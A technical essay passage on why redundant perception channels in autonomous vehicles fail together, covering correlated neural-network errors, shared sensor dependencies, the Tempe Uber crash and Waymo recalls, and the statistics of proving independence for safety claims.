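Suppose two networks are each right on 900 of 1,000 images. If they were independent, they would agree on 82% of the images and both be wrong on about ten. If they actually agree on 94%, they are both wrong on 70, and κ is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. For two equally accurate models, κ equals the failure correlation ρ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that the second of two such models behaves as if it copied the first on a fraction κ of the images and answered independently on the rest.

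If the networks differ in accuracy, the maximum possible κ is lower, so κ, like ρ, can be low even if the less accurate network fails on every image that the other fails on. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that κ also does not depend on which wrong answer each network gives. That matters when networks vote on the type of traffic sign, because two different mistakes may cancel out, but not when they miss an object.

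Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test images included line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks' errors were very consistent across families, and slightly more so within them. The highest error consistency, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18.

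Changing the training objective did not reduce shared errors either. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) compared networks trained on labelled images with self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels. Networks from different groups shared errors as much as networks from the same group did.

These values are not precise to three decimal places. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for κ can be about 0.2 wide, and some of the tests by Geirhos and colleagues used only 160 images. Klein and colleagues conclude that many published differences between individual vision models are not statistically significant, although the broad difference between models and people remains.

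### Why networks share errors

Some images may be hard for any network because they do not contain enough information. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, found a probable case in aerial images of farmland. They trained ten very different kinds of model, from decision trees to transformers, to identify the land cover in each pixel from its colour spectrum. They trained each model five times with different random numbers. Of 39,191 test pixels, all ten models misclassified 1,156 in all five runs. In the one run they analysed in detail, 83% of the errors on pixels that every model misclassified were the same mistake of labelling one particular class as another.

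Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes have spectra too similar to tell apart. If so, an eleventh model would not help, but a sensor that measures something other than spectra might. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because all ten models were trained on the same part of one scene, and that part may not be typical of the rest.

Comparisons with people suggest that the networks' shared errors come partly from how they learn, and only partly from hard images. In the tests with combined shapes and textures, consistency averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and a typical network. If the images had been hard for everyone, people and networks should have failed on the same ones. The difference seems smaller for newer models. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models on a newer set of distorted images.

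Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of the correlated errors, and the letter experiment gives this some support: ρ fell from 0.71 to 0.58 when the networks learned from different images. But those images came from two halves of the same collection. Splitting a collection prevents two networks from memorising the same examples, but if the collection contains no overturned lorries, neither half does. The experiment therefore cannot show how much correlation would remain between networks trained on separate collections.

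Wrong labels can make networks look more correlated than they are. If 1% of a test set has wrong labels and two networks each make independent mistakes on 1% of the images, their measured ρ will be about 0.5. This correlation comes entirely from the mislabelled images, because the test marks both networks wrong whenever they correctly identify one. Wrong labels might also explain some of the errors that two confident networks shared in the letter experiment, though Gottschalk and colleagues did not check the labels.

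The opposite error is more dangerous. If annotators omit half-hidden pedestrians from both the training and test labels, the test will mark the resulting misses as correct. The measured correlation then excludes the failures that matter most. A simulator avoids human labelling mistakes in the test, so such mistakes cannot explain the errors that Nagao and Machida's detectors shared.

Networks may also rely on the same misleading features. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues more generally that if models share features that predict the answer well, their other differences hardly matter and their errors become similar. It found positive error correlations between all the models it compared on the same data.

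Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether backgrounds that cause errors in some networks also cause errors in others. Li cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto eight kinds of background, and used twenty networks to find the hardest combination, in which each type of object had its own background. Li then tried that combination on other networks, all from different architecture families, using new photographs. These networks were 43.7% accurate with that combination, compared with 50.3% with random combinations.

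The objects stayed the same, so the fall in accuracy must come from the backgrounds or from how the networks used them. Aeroplanes show the effect most clearly. Compared with plain grey, a background of buildings lowered the first twenty networks' accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 percentage points, while clouds lowered it by only four. The networks seem to have learned to associate aeroplanes with the sky. All of them were trained to recognise ImageNet's categories, so they may well have learned this association from the same photographs. If so, the shared data would have led them to rely on the same features, and therefore to make similar errors.

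Li's result is narrower than the average suggests, because most of the fall in accuracy came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, accuracy still fell, but not by enough to meet Li's criterion. A perception network for driving could have a similar weakness if its detections depend on vehicles being upright on a road surface.

It is not clear whether more accurate perception networks will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, more accurate pairs gave the same wrong answer more often. If perception networks behave similarly, each new generation will make fewer mistakes, but a second network will catch a smaller share of them.

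### What an imperfect ensemble is still worth

Two networks with correlated errors can still be better than one. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked recent models that take both images and text to report the objects in an image and their positions. On a second try, GPT-6.1 repeated the same wrong position in 83% of its errors, whereas a different model gave that position in only 39%. The corresponding figures were 64% and 29% for Sonnet 5.5, and 73% and 48% for Gemini 3.8. A second model therefore exposed many errors that asking the same model again did not, although a large share remained undetected.

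In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) measured how much voting improves traffic sign recognition. They trained three networks on the same set of German traffic signs and tested them on about 6,300 other images. They also graded mistakes by their likely consequences, so reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 counts as severe, while confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing does not.

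| System | Correct | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Sum of the networks' probabilities | 98.32% | 14 |
| Weighted sum of probabilities | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote did better than the average network but worse than the best one. It was wrong on about 134 images, and at least two networks were wrong on each of them. If the networks had failed independently, two or more would have been wrong on only about 19 images. The voting rule was also at a disadvantage because it used the answer from AlexNet, the least reliable network, when all three gave different answers.

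Adding up probabilities worked better because a confident network could outweigh two uncertain ones. The weighted version gave more influence to networks whose mistakes on a separate set of images were less risky. It made 14% fewer errors than EfficientNetB0 alone and reduced severe errors from 17 to 11. When Gao and colleagues divided the images differently, severe errors fell only from 16 to 14, so the size of the reduction in severe errors is uncertain.

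The advantage was larger on images that the researchers had altered slightly to make the networks misclassify them. In one such test, the best single network recognised 57% of the signs and the weighted system recognised 62%, which still left more than a third unrecognised. The weighted system made 48 severe errors, while each single network made at least 118.

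## Shared causes that remain when both sensors and networks differ

Most of the network pairs in the previous section learned from the same kind of image. Suppose instead that one channel uses only cameras, another uses only lidar and radar, and each has its own neural network. This pair avoids some of the problems described so far. In fog, for example, the second channel should still have its radar. But both channels are parts of the same car, and often of the same development project, so they can share causes of failure at every step from the sensor mountings to the brakes. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* nevertheless treats two separate sensing subsystems as independent and multiplies their failure probabilities.

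### Mounting, power and cleaning

A camera and a lidar may sit in the same roof unit, so one impact can tilt both. They may also share a battery, a network switch and a computer. If the only network switch fails, having a second sensor does not help. Ferreira and Fallahi model a driverless car as layers that include sensing, computing, communication and power, and rate each capability by the weakest layer it needs.

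Ferreira and Fallahi's formula for overlapping sensors has the form 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which looks like the multiplication rule for independent events. They warn that the formula is not a probability model and that engineers must model common-cause effects separately.

Cleaning can be another shared dependency. If one tank of washer fluid supplies both the camera and the lidar, an empty tank in winter lets salt and dirt build up on both. The second channel may then have to recognise pedestrians from radar alone, which is much harder than with lidar.

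Engineers can find many of these dependencies by tracing wires and pipes, and a car can easily detect that a sensor has lost power. A sensor that keeps delivering plausible but wrong data is harder to detect.

### Calibration and clocks

To place an object on the road, the car must know where each sensor points and when it took the measurement. Vibration, temperature changes and ageing can gradually shift a sensor's alignment. Possenti and colleagues point out that this can undermine redundancy "while each sensor still appears healthy". The camera image is still sharp and the lidar still returns plenty of points, but the car places objects in the wrong position. At a distance of 50 metres, a two-degree alignment error shifts an object's estimated position sideways by 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane.

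If a camera and a lidar are mounted in the same roof unit and the whole unit turns out of alignment, both sensors place an obstacle in the same wrong position. Comparing their outputs does not reveal the error, but a radar in the bumper might. If only the camera turns, the two sensors place the same obstacle in different positions. The car can detect the mismatch, but a voting scheme that requires matching positions may treat the detections as two unconfirmed objects, and the car may not brake.

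Timing errors also make objects appear in the wrong place, and if both channels take their time from one faulty clock, their errors can match. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second. Possenti and colleagues classify timing errors as software faults because they come from delays or wrong time stamps in the sensors' built-in software. Their open-source fault simulator can delay camera and lidar data by up to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels 22 metres. It can also make a camera repeat its last good image, so a camera that fails on an empty road keeps showing an empty road.

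Some faults do serious harm only in combination. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a small crack in a lens that lets in moisture, which scatters the light. They also list misalignment combined with fog. In a two-channel car, a misaligned lidar might do little harm until fog disables the camera. The symptoms of combined faults can look like ordinary clutter, so monitors designed for single faults may miss them.

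Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations from lists of single faults. Their simulator handles each sensor's data separately, and they have not calibrated its severity levels against real degraded sensors. The simulator can help engineers test how a car responds to a fault, but not estimate how often two sensors fail together. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors to find calibration faults, and checking time stamps and frame sequences to find software faults.

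### Labels made from the other sensor's data

Two networks with different inputs can still learn from the same labels. Annotators may mark objects in the lidar data, which gives accurate positions, and developers may then train a camera network on those labels. *RCooper* (2024), which describes a dataset from roadside cameras and lidars, used lidar-based labels for its camera experiments too. It warns that users may need to filter these labels because the lidars have a longer range than the cameras.

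Objects that the lidar misses are a greater safety concern. Dark or absorbent materials sometimes reflect too little laser light to register. An annotator who works only from lidar points may not mark a pedestrian wearing a coat made of such a material. The camera may show the person clearly, but that part of the image will be background in the training data.

If labels made from lidar data repeatedly omit pedestrians in similar coats, the camera network may learn to ignore the same people that the lidar misses. A physical limit of the lidar can then cause failures in both channels. Occasional random omissions would do less harm, because correct labels for similar pedestrians would outweigh them. Annotators can prevent much of this problem by also checking the camera images.

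### One list of classes and one fleet

Networks usually learn to recognise a fixed list of object classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no class for dogs. That network cannot classify the dog correctly, and neither can a lidar network that uses the same list.

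An overturned truck poses a different problem because it belongs to a familiar class but looks atypical. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues note that backup sensors do not solve this kind of problem, which is true if both networks have learned only what upright trucks look like. But a lidar can still detect a solid object in the lane, so a channel that brakes for any large obstacle could help. It would need a way to avoid braking for harmless things such as steam.

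Cars that collect training data often record from all their sensors at once. *CoreNet* (2025) describes the public driving dataset nuScenes as having ten object classes and pairing six camera images with each lidar scan. Developers can train both camera and lidar networks on its 700 training scenes, in which case both networks' training data has the same gaps.

Splitting the same driving distance between two fleets does not reduce the chance that both miss a rare situation. Suppose the situation occurs at random, on average once per million kilometres. A single fleet that drives a million kilometres has a 37% chance of missing it. If two fleets drive half a million kilometres each, each has a 61% chance of missing it, and the chance that both miss it is 0.61 × 0.61, or 37%. Separate fleets reduce this chance only if they drive further in total, or in places where the situation is more common.

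Shared weaknesses can also be deliberate targets: researchers have built objects that camera and lidar detectors both miss.

### Counting the objects that both detectors miss

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar-only detector (TransFusion-L) on the same real-road scenes from nuScenes. They counted how many of the 187,544 labelled objects both detectors missed.

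| | Lidar detector found it | Lidar detector missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector found it | 37.8% | 8.6% | 46.4% |
| Camera detector missed it | 22.4% | 31.2% | 53.6% |
| Total | 60.2% | 39.8% | 100% |

The share of objects that both detectors missed was 31.2%, compared with the 21.3% expected if their misses were independent. This corresponds to a failure correlation ρ of 0.40. The lidar detector missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector missed, but only 19% of those that the camera detector found.

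These miss rates are much higher than those of a complete driving system should be, partly because the test was strict. The detectors had to find each object in a single frame, wherever it was around the car. Seen from above, the detected box also had to overlap the true one by more than 30% of their combined area. For a pedestrian's box 70 centimetres wide, a position error of just under 40 centimetres would count as a miss, even though a car could still brake for the pedestrian. The overlap requirement probably affects the camera more, since it measures distance only indirectly.

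Distance is one shared cause of misses. An object twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels and receives about a quarter as many laser pulses. The next table, calculated from the results of Cao and colleagues, shows that misses coincide even among objects at similar distances.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both missed, if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
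| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Applying the multiplication rule separately to each distance band predicts that both detectors would miss about 24% of all objects. Differences between the bands therefore explain only about a quarter of the excess over 21.3%. Some of the rest probably comes from small or partly hidden objects. For example, both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few lidar points.

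The two detectors had trouble with somewhat different objects. The camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), which also used nuScenes, found that distance affected pedestrian detection more for camera detectors than for lidar detectors. The lidar detectors were better at detecting fast-moving pedestrians.

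Better networks can make a second sensor more useful. When Cao and colleagues repeated the test with two weaker camera detectors, the weakest found about 13% of the pedestrians that the lidar detector missed, compared with 27% for StreamPETR.

Both detectors were trained on nuScenes, with the same classes and labels, so the study cannot separate physical causes from shared training. Training them on data from different fleets and repeating the count would help separate the two. Cao and colleagues also did not include radar or analyse the effect of weather, so the correlation for a full lidar-radar channel could be higher or lower. No count of this kind can include objects missing from the labels.

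### Tempe: a pedestrian lost in tracking

Even if both channels detect an obstacle, later software must still match the two detections to the same object, predict its path and decide whether to brake.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did. The car had a lidar, eight radars and several cameras, and reported no sensor failures.

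| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
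| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted a crossing from her movement.

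The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. By the time the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within those limits. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

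After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and tested a new version on the recorded sensor data. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version correctly identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. Although Uber ran the simulation itself and the new version contained other changes, the result is still strong evidence that the original sensor data were good enough to identify the pedestrian in time to brake.

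The shared cause was therefore in the software that processed the sensor data. The changing classifications were perception errors, and the later logic turned them into a failure to stop. Lidar, radar and cameras all fed the same tracking software, so they formed one channel in the sense used here, and adding another sensor to it would not have fixed the tracking.

Volvo, which built the car, had equipped it with a separate automatic emergency braking system that might have helped, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB gives two reasons, both involving resources the two systems shared. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have misinterpreted each other's signals, and the brake controller had no way to decide between conflicting commands.

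In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse at night. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for braking commands, which allowed the two systems to operate together.

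The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also found that Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision contributed.

### Waymo: a pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in 672 driverless cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company explains that such a collision could happen if four conditions were all true:

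- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on
- the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path
- there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score there, but the score presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. The perception system must have detected the pole to give it a score, so a complete failure of sensing is unlikely. The error was in the score, and neither the map nor the planning software corrected it. Waymo also does not state whether a neural network produced the score, so the error could have been in learned perception or in hand-written rules.

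According to Waymo, its mapping specifications called for a hard road edge near poles, which would have helped keep the car away even if the score was wrong. The edge was missing from the map and the score was low, so both protections failed together. Waymo corrected both by updating the software and the map. If every sensor's data passed through the same scoring step, detecting the pole with a second sensor would not have been enough to prevent the collision.

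Later Waymo recalls involved errors at different points in the system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo attributes them to how its system detected or responded to the barriers, without separating the two. Chains are thin enough to be hard for both cameras and lidar to detect, but a software update greatly reduced the risk, which suggests that the sensors often recorded enough to avoid a collision.

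In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the problem was more clearly in the logic that runs after perception. On faster roads, a Waymo car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which cars did not recognise signs closing a motorway ramp and drove into construction zones. Learned perception is a more likely source of that error, and lidar and radar provide little backup for reading signs.

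## Multiplying failure rates: the argument and the evidence it needs

Manufacturers value independent channels partly because independence would let them support a safety claim with much less testing. If a system fails each trial with probability p, its chance of getting through N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. So N trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3/N. Showing that a car causes a fatal crash less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of driving without one.

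*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, proposes that target, which is a thousand times stricter than the human rate. They point out that changing a single line of the planning software would require restarting the drive.

Redundancy seems to offer a way out. The argument has three premises:

1. Tests can show that each channel fails no more than, say, once in 10,000 demands.
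2. The car stays safe as long as either channel works.
3. The channels fail independently, or nearly so.

If all three are true, the car fails at most about once in 100 million demands. Showing this directly would take 300 million demands, but testing each channel takes only 30,000. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues report in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that ISO 21448 allows easier test targets for redundant channels on this basis. Engineers must first check that the channels have no shared failure modes, or include the dependence in their statistical model.

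### Mobileye's two self-driving systems

Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has made this argument for years. According to its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), many other developers combine all their sensors into one model of the surroundings. Mobileye instead tests one fleet of cars on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone, and plans to put both systems into the production car. Shashua, its chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same time.

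According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validating each software update takes hundreds of millions of hours of data if the car combines its sensors early, but tens of thousands of hours per channel if the channels are separate. In an account of its safety methodology, Mobileye describes the system's probability of missing a critical object as the product of its two subsystems' probabilities of missing it.

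The design has a real advantage over combining the sensors early: if the cameras fail, the radar and lidar can keep the car going.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, by Jack Weast of Intel and Mobileye, sets out the calculation in the most detail. Weast's target is one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. If the camera system and the radar-lidar system each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, Weast calculates that they fail together once in 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours. The estimate that a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000-hour rate in a few months is about right, because 30,000 hours without a failure is 300 hours per car.

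Several of Weast's other figures are wrong:

| Calculation | Weast's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 10 million hours at 30 mph | 30 billion miles | 300 million miles |
| One failure in 100 million hours, compared with one human injury crash in 50,000 | 10,000 times safer | 2,000 times safer |
| Time needed to drive 100 million hours at two hours a day | 10,000 years | 137,000 years |

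These slips don't affect the main argument, although the first makes direct testing look a hundred times harder than it is.

The units are a more serious problem, because multiplying hours by hours gives square hours. The calculation works only if each hour counts as one trial and the pair fails whenever both channels fail within the same hour. With one-minute trials, the same assumptions give one joint failure in six billion hours. With one-day trials, they give one in about four million hours, which misses the target. Counting failures per demand instead of per hour avoids the problem, because both channels then face the same obstacle at the same moment.

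### What counts as a failure, and whether one channel is enough

A test of the first premise also needs a definition of failure. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (MTBF stands for mean time between failures), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimated how often perception errors lead to collisions. Using drone recordings of German motorways, they calculated that cars spend about 20% of their time in situations where missing the vehicle ahead could cause a crash. To have no more than one severe collision in a million hours, a car could therefore make at most one severe miss in 200,000 hours.

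To show how the model works, Oboril and colleagues ran a research lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings. It made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a failure gives 12 failures an hour, while counting each miss once gives two. They acknowledge that counting frames ignores how long each error lasts. The choice changes one channel's failure rate almost sixfold, and the product of two such rates about thirtyfold.

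The model also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Spray from a lorry could violate this assumption, since the spray is likely to be worst when the car is close behind the lorry.

If either channel can trigger the brakes, one working channel is enough, but the false alarms from both add up. If each channel raises one false alarm per 10,000 hours, a fleet of 10,000 cars in constant use would brake needlessly about twice an hour. Weast considers this uncomfortable but safe, so long as other drivers keep their distance. One working channel is not enough under the two-out-of-three vote that Werling and colleagues favour, or for tasks that only one sensor can do.

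### Allowing some joint failures

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not require full independence in 2017. They call two channels "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(A fails) × P(B fails).

With a c of 10, the condition allows up to ten times as many joint failures as independence predicts. It sets no lower limit because failing together less often than predicted does no harm.

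They apply it to three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three pairs, and each pair fails together with probability at most cp², so the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same limit applies to false alarms, giving a total of

P(dangerous miss or false alarm) ≤ 6cp².

They conclude that about 100,000 examples per subsystem can replace a billion for the system as a whole. But when p is one in 100,000, the total stays below one in a billion only if c is below about 1.7, which is very close to full independence.

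The argument would still hold with a larger c if c were a true constant. With a c of 100, each subsystem would need about 2.3 million hours of testing without a failure instead of 300,000, which is still far less than three billion.

But c is likely to grow as the channels improve, as it did for the programs that van der Meulen and Revilla tested. The smallest c that satisfies the condition is the ratio of actual to predicted joint failures. If the correlation ρ stays the same, this ratio rises as failures become rarer. With ρ = 0.01, it is about 1.1 for channels that fail once in ten trials and about 1,000 for channels that fail once in 100,000.

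A small c measured on weak detectors therefore doesn't show that c would be small for reliable ones. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested missed the same objects only 1.46 times as often as independence predicts, which would satisfy the 2017 condition. But they missed 54% and 40% of the objects, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.9. If the correlation of 0.40 between their misses also held for channels that fail once in 100,000 trials, c would be about 40,000.

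Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend their condition by comparing how the sensors fail. Metal objects can cause errors in radar but not cameras, while bad weather affects cameras but not radar. They accept that fog affects both camera and lidar, but expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report nonexistent ones. This is only partly right, because a lidar in fog can report a false object nearby and miss a pedestrian behind it.

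They add that a lidar in heavy fog would make the car slow down, so mistakes would be less dangerous. Slowing down is a sensible safeguard against conditions the car recognises, but it does not help with an overturned lorry on a clear day.

Later versions of the argument dropped the constant. Weast multiplied the probabilities. In their 2024 slides, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz assume that camera, radar and lidar fail independently, so if each fails with probability ε, a majority vote fails with a probability proportional to ε².

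The result also extends to questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane runs. A primary system proposes an answer, a guardian checks it, and a fallback system supplies another answer if the guardian rejects the first. The final answer is wrong only if at least two of the three fail, so the probability of a wrong answer is again proportional to ε² if their failures are independent.

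Mobileye's safety target has changed too. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a car to fail no more often than human drivers do and to avoid unreasonable risks, since they do not consider a good accident record sufficient. The new statistical target is much easier to test. By Weast's figure of one human injury crash in 50,000 hours, 150,000 hours without such a crash would be enough, with no need to multiply failure rates.

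### The effect of a small correlation

Suppose that two channels each miss one demand in 10,000 and that their failure correlation is 0.01. By the formula in the section on task difficulty,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ 0.00000001 + 0.000001.

That is about one in a million, instead of the one in 100 million expected if the failures were independent. With Weast's one-hour trials, the pair would fail about once in a million hours, ten times the target rate. To meet the target, the correlation would have to be below about 0.0009, which means the radar-lidar system would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 dangers that the cameras miss.

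Gottschalk and colleagues, whose networks for letters and photographs had correlations of 0.57 to 0.74, calculated what a small correlation would mean for testing. They started from the roughly 250 million kilometres that Germans drove per road death in 2019. Their most favourable estimate for testing a whole perception system directly is built up as follows:

- one labelled image for every 10 metres of those 250 million kilometres makes 25 billion images
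- 95% confidence requires three times as many
- a car that is ten times safer than a human driver requires ten times as many again
- allowing perception only half of the acceptable risk doubles the number, to 1.5 trillion.

The table compares this with testing two redundant channels. The costs assume €0.775 per image, their lowest estimate.

| System under test | Labelled images | Labelling cost |
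|---|---|---|
| Whole system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

The direct test would cost about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Under the least favourable assumptions, it would need 23,000 trillion images. If failures are independent, a large company could afford the testing required, but a correlation of 0.01 would make that testing 700 times larger.

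The figure of 52 million, like Weast's, depends on the length of a trial, which the calculation takes to be one kilometre. If each image were a trial, two independent channels would need only about five million. With a correlation of 0.01, the trial length hardly matters, because almost all joint failures then come from the term ρp, which grows in proportion to that length.

### Proving that the correlation is low

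A manufacturer could reply that its channels are much less correlated than that. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore also calculated how much data it would take to prove this. For two channels to gain nearly the full benefit of multiplication, ρ has to be about as small as p. But the uncertainty in a measured correlation is roughly 1/√N after N trials, so it shrinks slowly. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is no larger than p takes about

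N ≈ 2.7/p²

trials at their 95% level. Since p² is the failure rate claimed for the pair, this is about as many trials as a direct test of the whole system would take.

Their formula relies on an approximation that may be poor for very rare failures, but a simpler calculation gives the same answer. When either channel can trigger the brakes, the system misses only when both channels miss. Showing that this happens in fewer than one in 100 million demands takes about 300 million demands without a joint miss, whether the aim is to test the channels' independence or the whole system.

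Even independent channels would probably fail that test if each missed exactly one demand in 10,000. On average, they would both miss three of the 300 million demands, and they would have only a 5% chance of avoiding a joint miss. For a 90% chance of passing, the true joint miss rate would have to be about one in three billion demands.

Testing the second channel only on obstacles the first one missed does not avoid the problem. The second channel would have to detect 30,000 of them in a row, and it would take about 300 million demands for the first to miss that many.

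Mobileye's separate test fleets cannot supply this evidence. A car with only cameras and a car with only radar and lidar never face the same demand, so their records contain no joint failures to count. If each channel passes a test of 30,000 demands, the results show only that the pair misses fewer than one demand in 10,000. The lower figure of one in 100 million comes entirely from assuming that the two channels fail independently.

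Recordings from cars with both systems would be more useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers can test each new version of the perception software on the same recordings, because the way a car drives has little effect on what its sensors record. Developers then don't have to repeat the driving, but somebody still has to establish what was on the road.

### Learning from disagreements

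When two channels disagree about whether an obstacle is present, at least one is wrong. A fleet can log these cases easily, and engineers need to examine only those recordings to find out which channel was wrong. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car that runs several different AI models alongside a separate perception path without AI, and proposes using recorded cases to retrain the models.

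Disagreements cannot reveal an obstacle that both channels missed. Suppose that a log contains a million obstacles, of which both channels reported 999,800, the cameras alone reported 100, and the radar-lidar system alone reported 100. If the channels are independent, the expected number of obstacles that both missed is

100 × 100 / 999,800 ≈ 0.01,

or about one in 100 million. But if there were also 100 pedestrians whom neither channel reported, the log would be exactly the same. The true rate of joint misses would then be one in 10,000.

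Agreement can raise confidence in a faulty channel. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) tests a method in which a car estimates the reliability of a roadside sensor unit by comparing the unit's list of objects with its own detections. When the car detected a bicycle that the unit had missed, the unit's estimated reliability fell sharply, then slowly recovered as the lists matched again. If the car had also missed the bicycle, the lists would have matched and the estimate would not have fallen.

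Retraining on disagreements can make each channel better without making the pair safer. Suppose each channel misses 100 obstacles in a million, and they have only one miss in common. If engineers use the disagreements to correct 90 of each channel's other 99 misses, each channel will miss ten in a million. Multiplying the failure rates implies a hundredfold improvement, but the pair still misses one obstacle in a million. Retraining might also correct the shared miss, but only if that miss resembles the logged disagreements closely enough.

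Other evidence can reveal some joint misses. A test driver may brake for something that neither channel reported, or both channels may detect a pedestrian at 20 metres whom they should have detected at 60. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe using later frames and a more powerful lidar to label recordings automatically. This could expose many late detections, but it is less likely to expose an object that the car never detected, and the better lidar may miss the same dark coat as the lidar it is checking.

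### Harder tests and simulation

Testing for joint failures in fog, spray and darkness can disprove a claim of independence with far fewer obstacles than testing on ordinary journeys. In the earlier example with two cameras, both missed an obstacle in fog with probability 0.01. A test with 300 obstacles in fog would therefore have a 95% chance of producing at least one joint miss. Ordinary journeys would need about 30,000 obstacles for the same chance.

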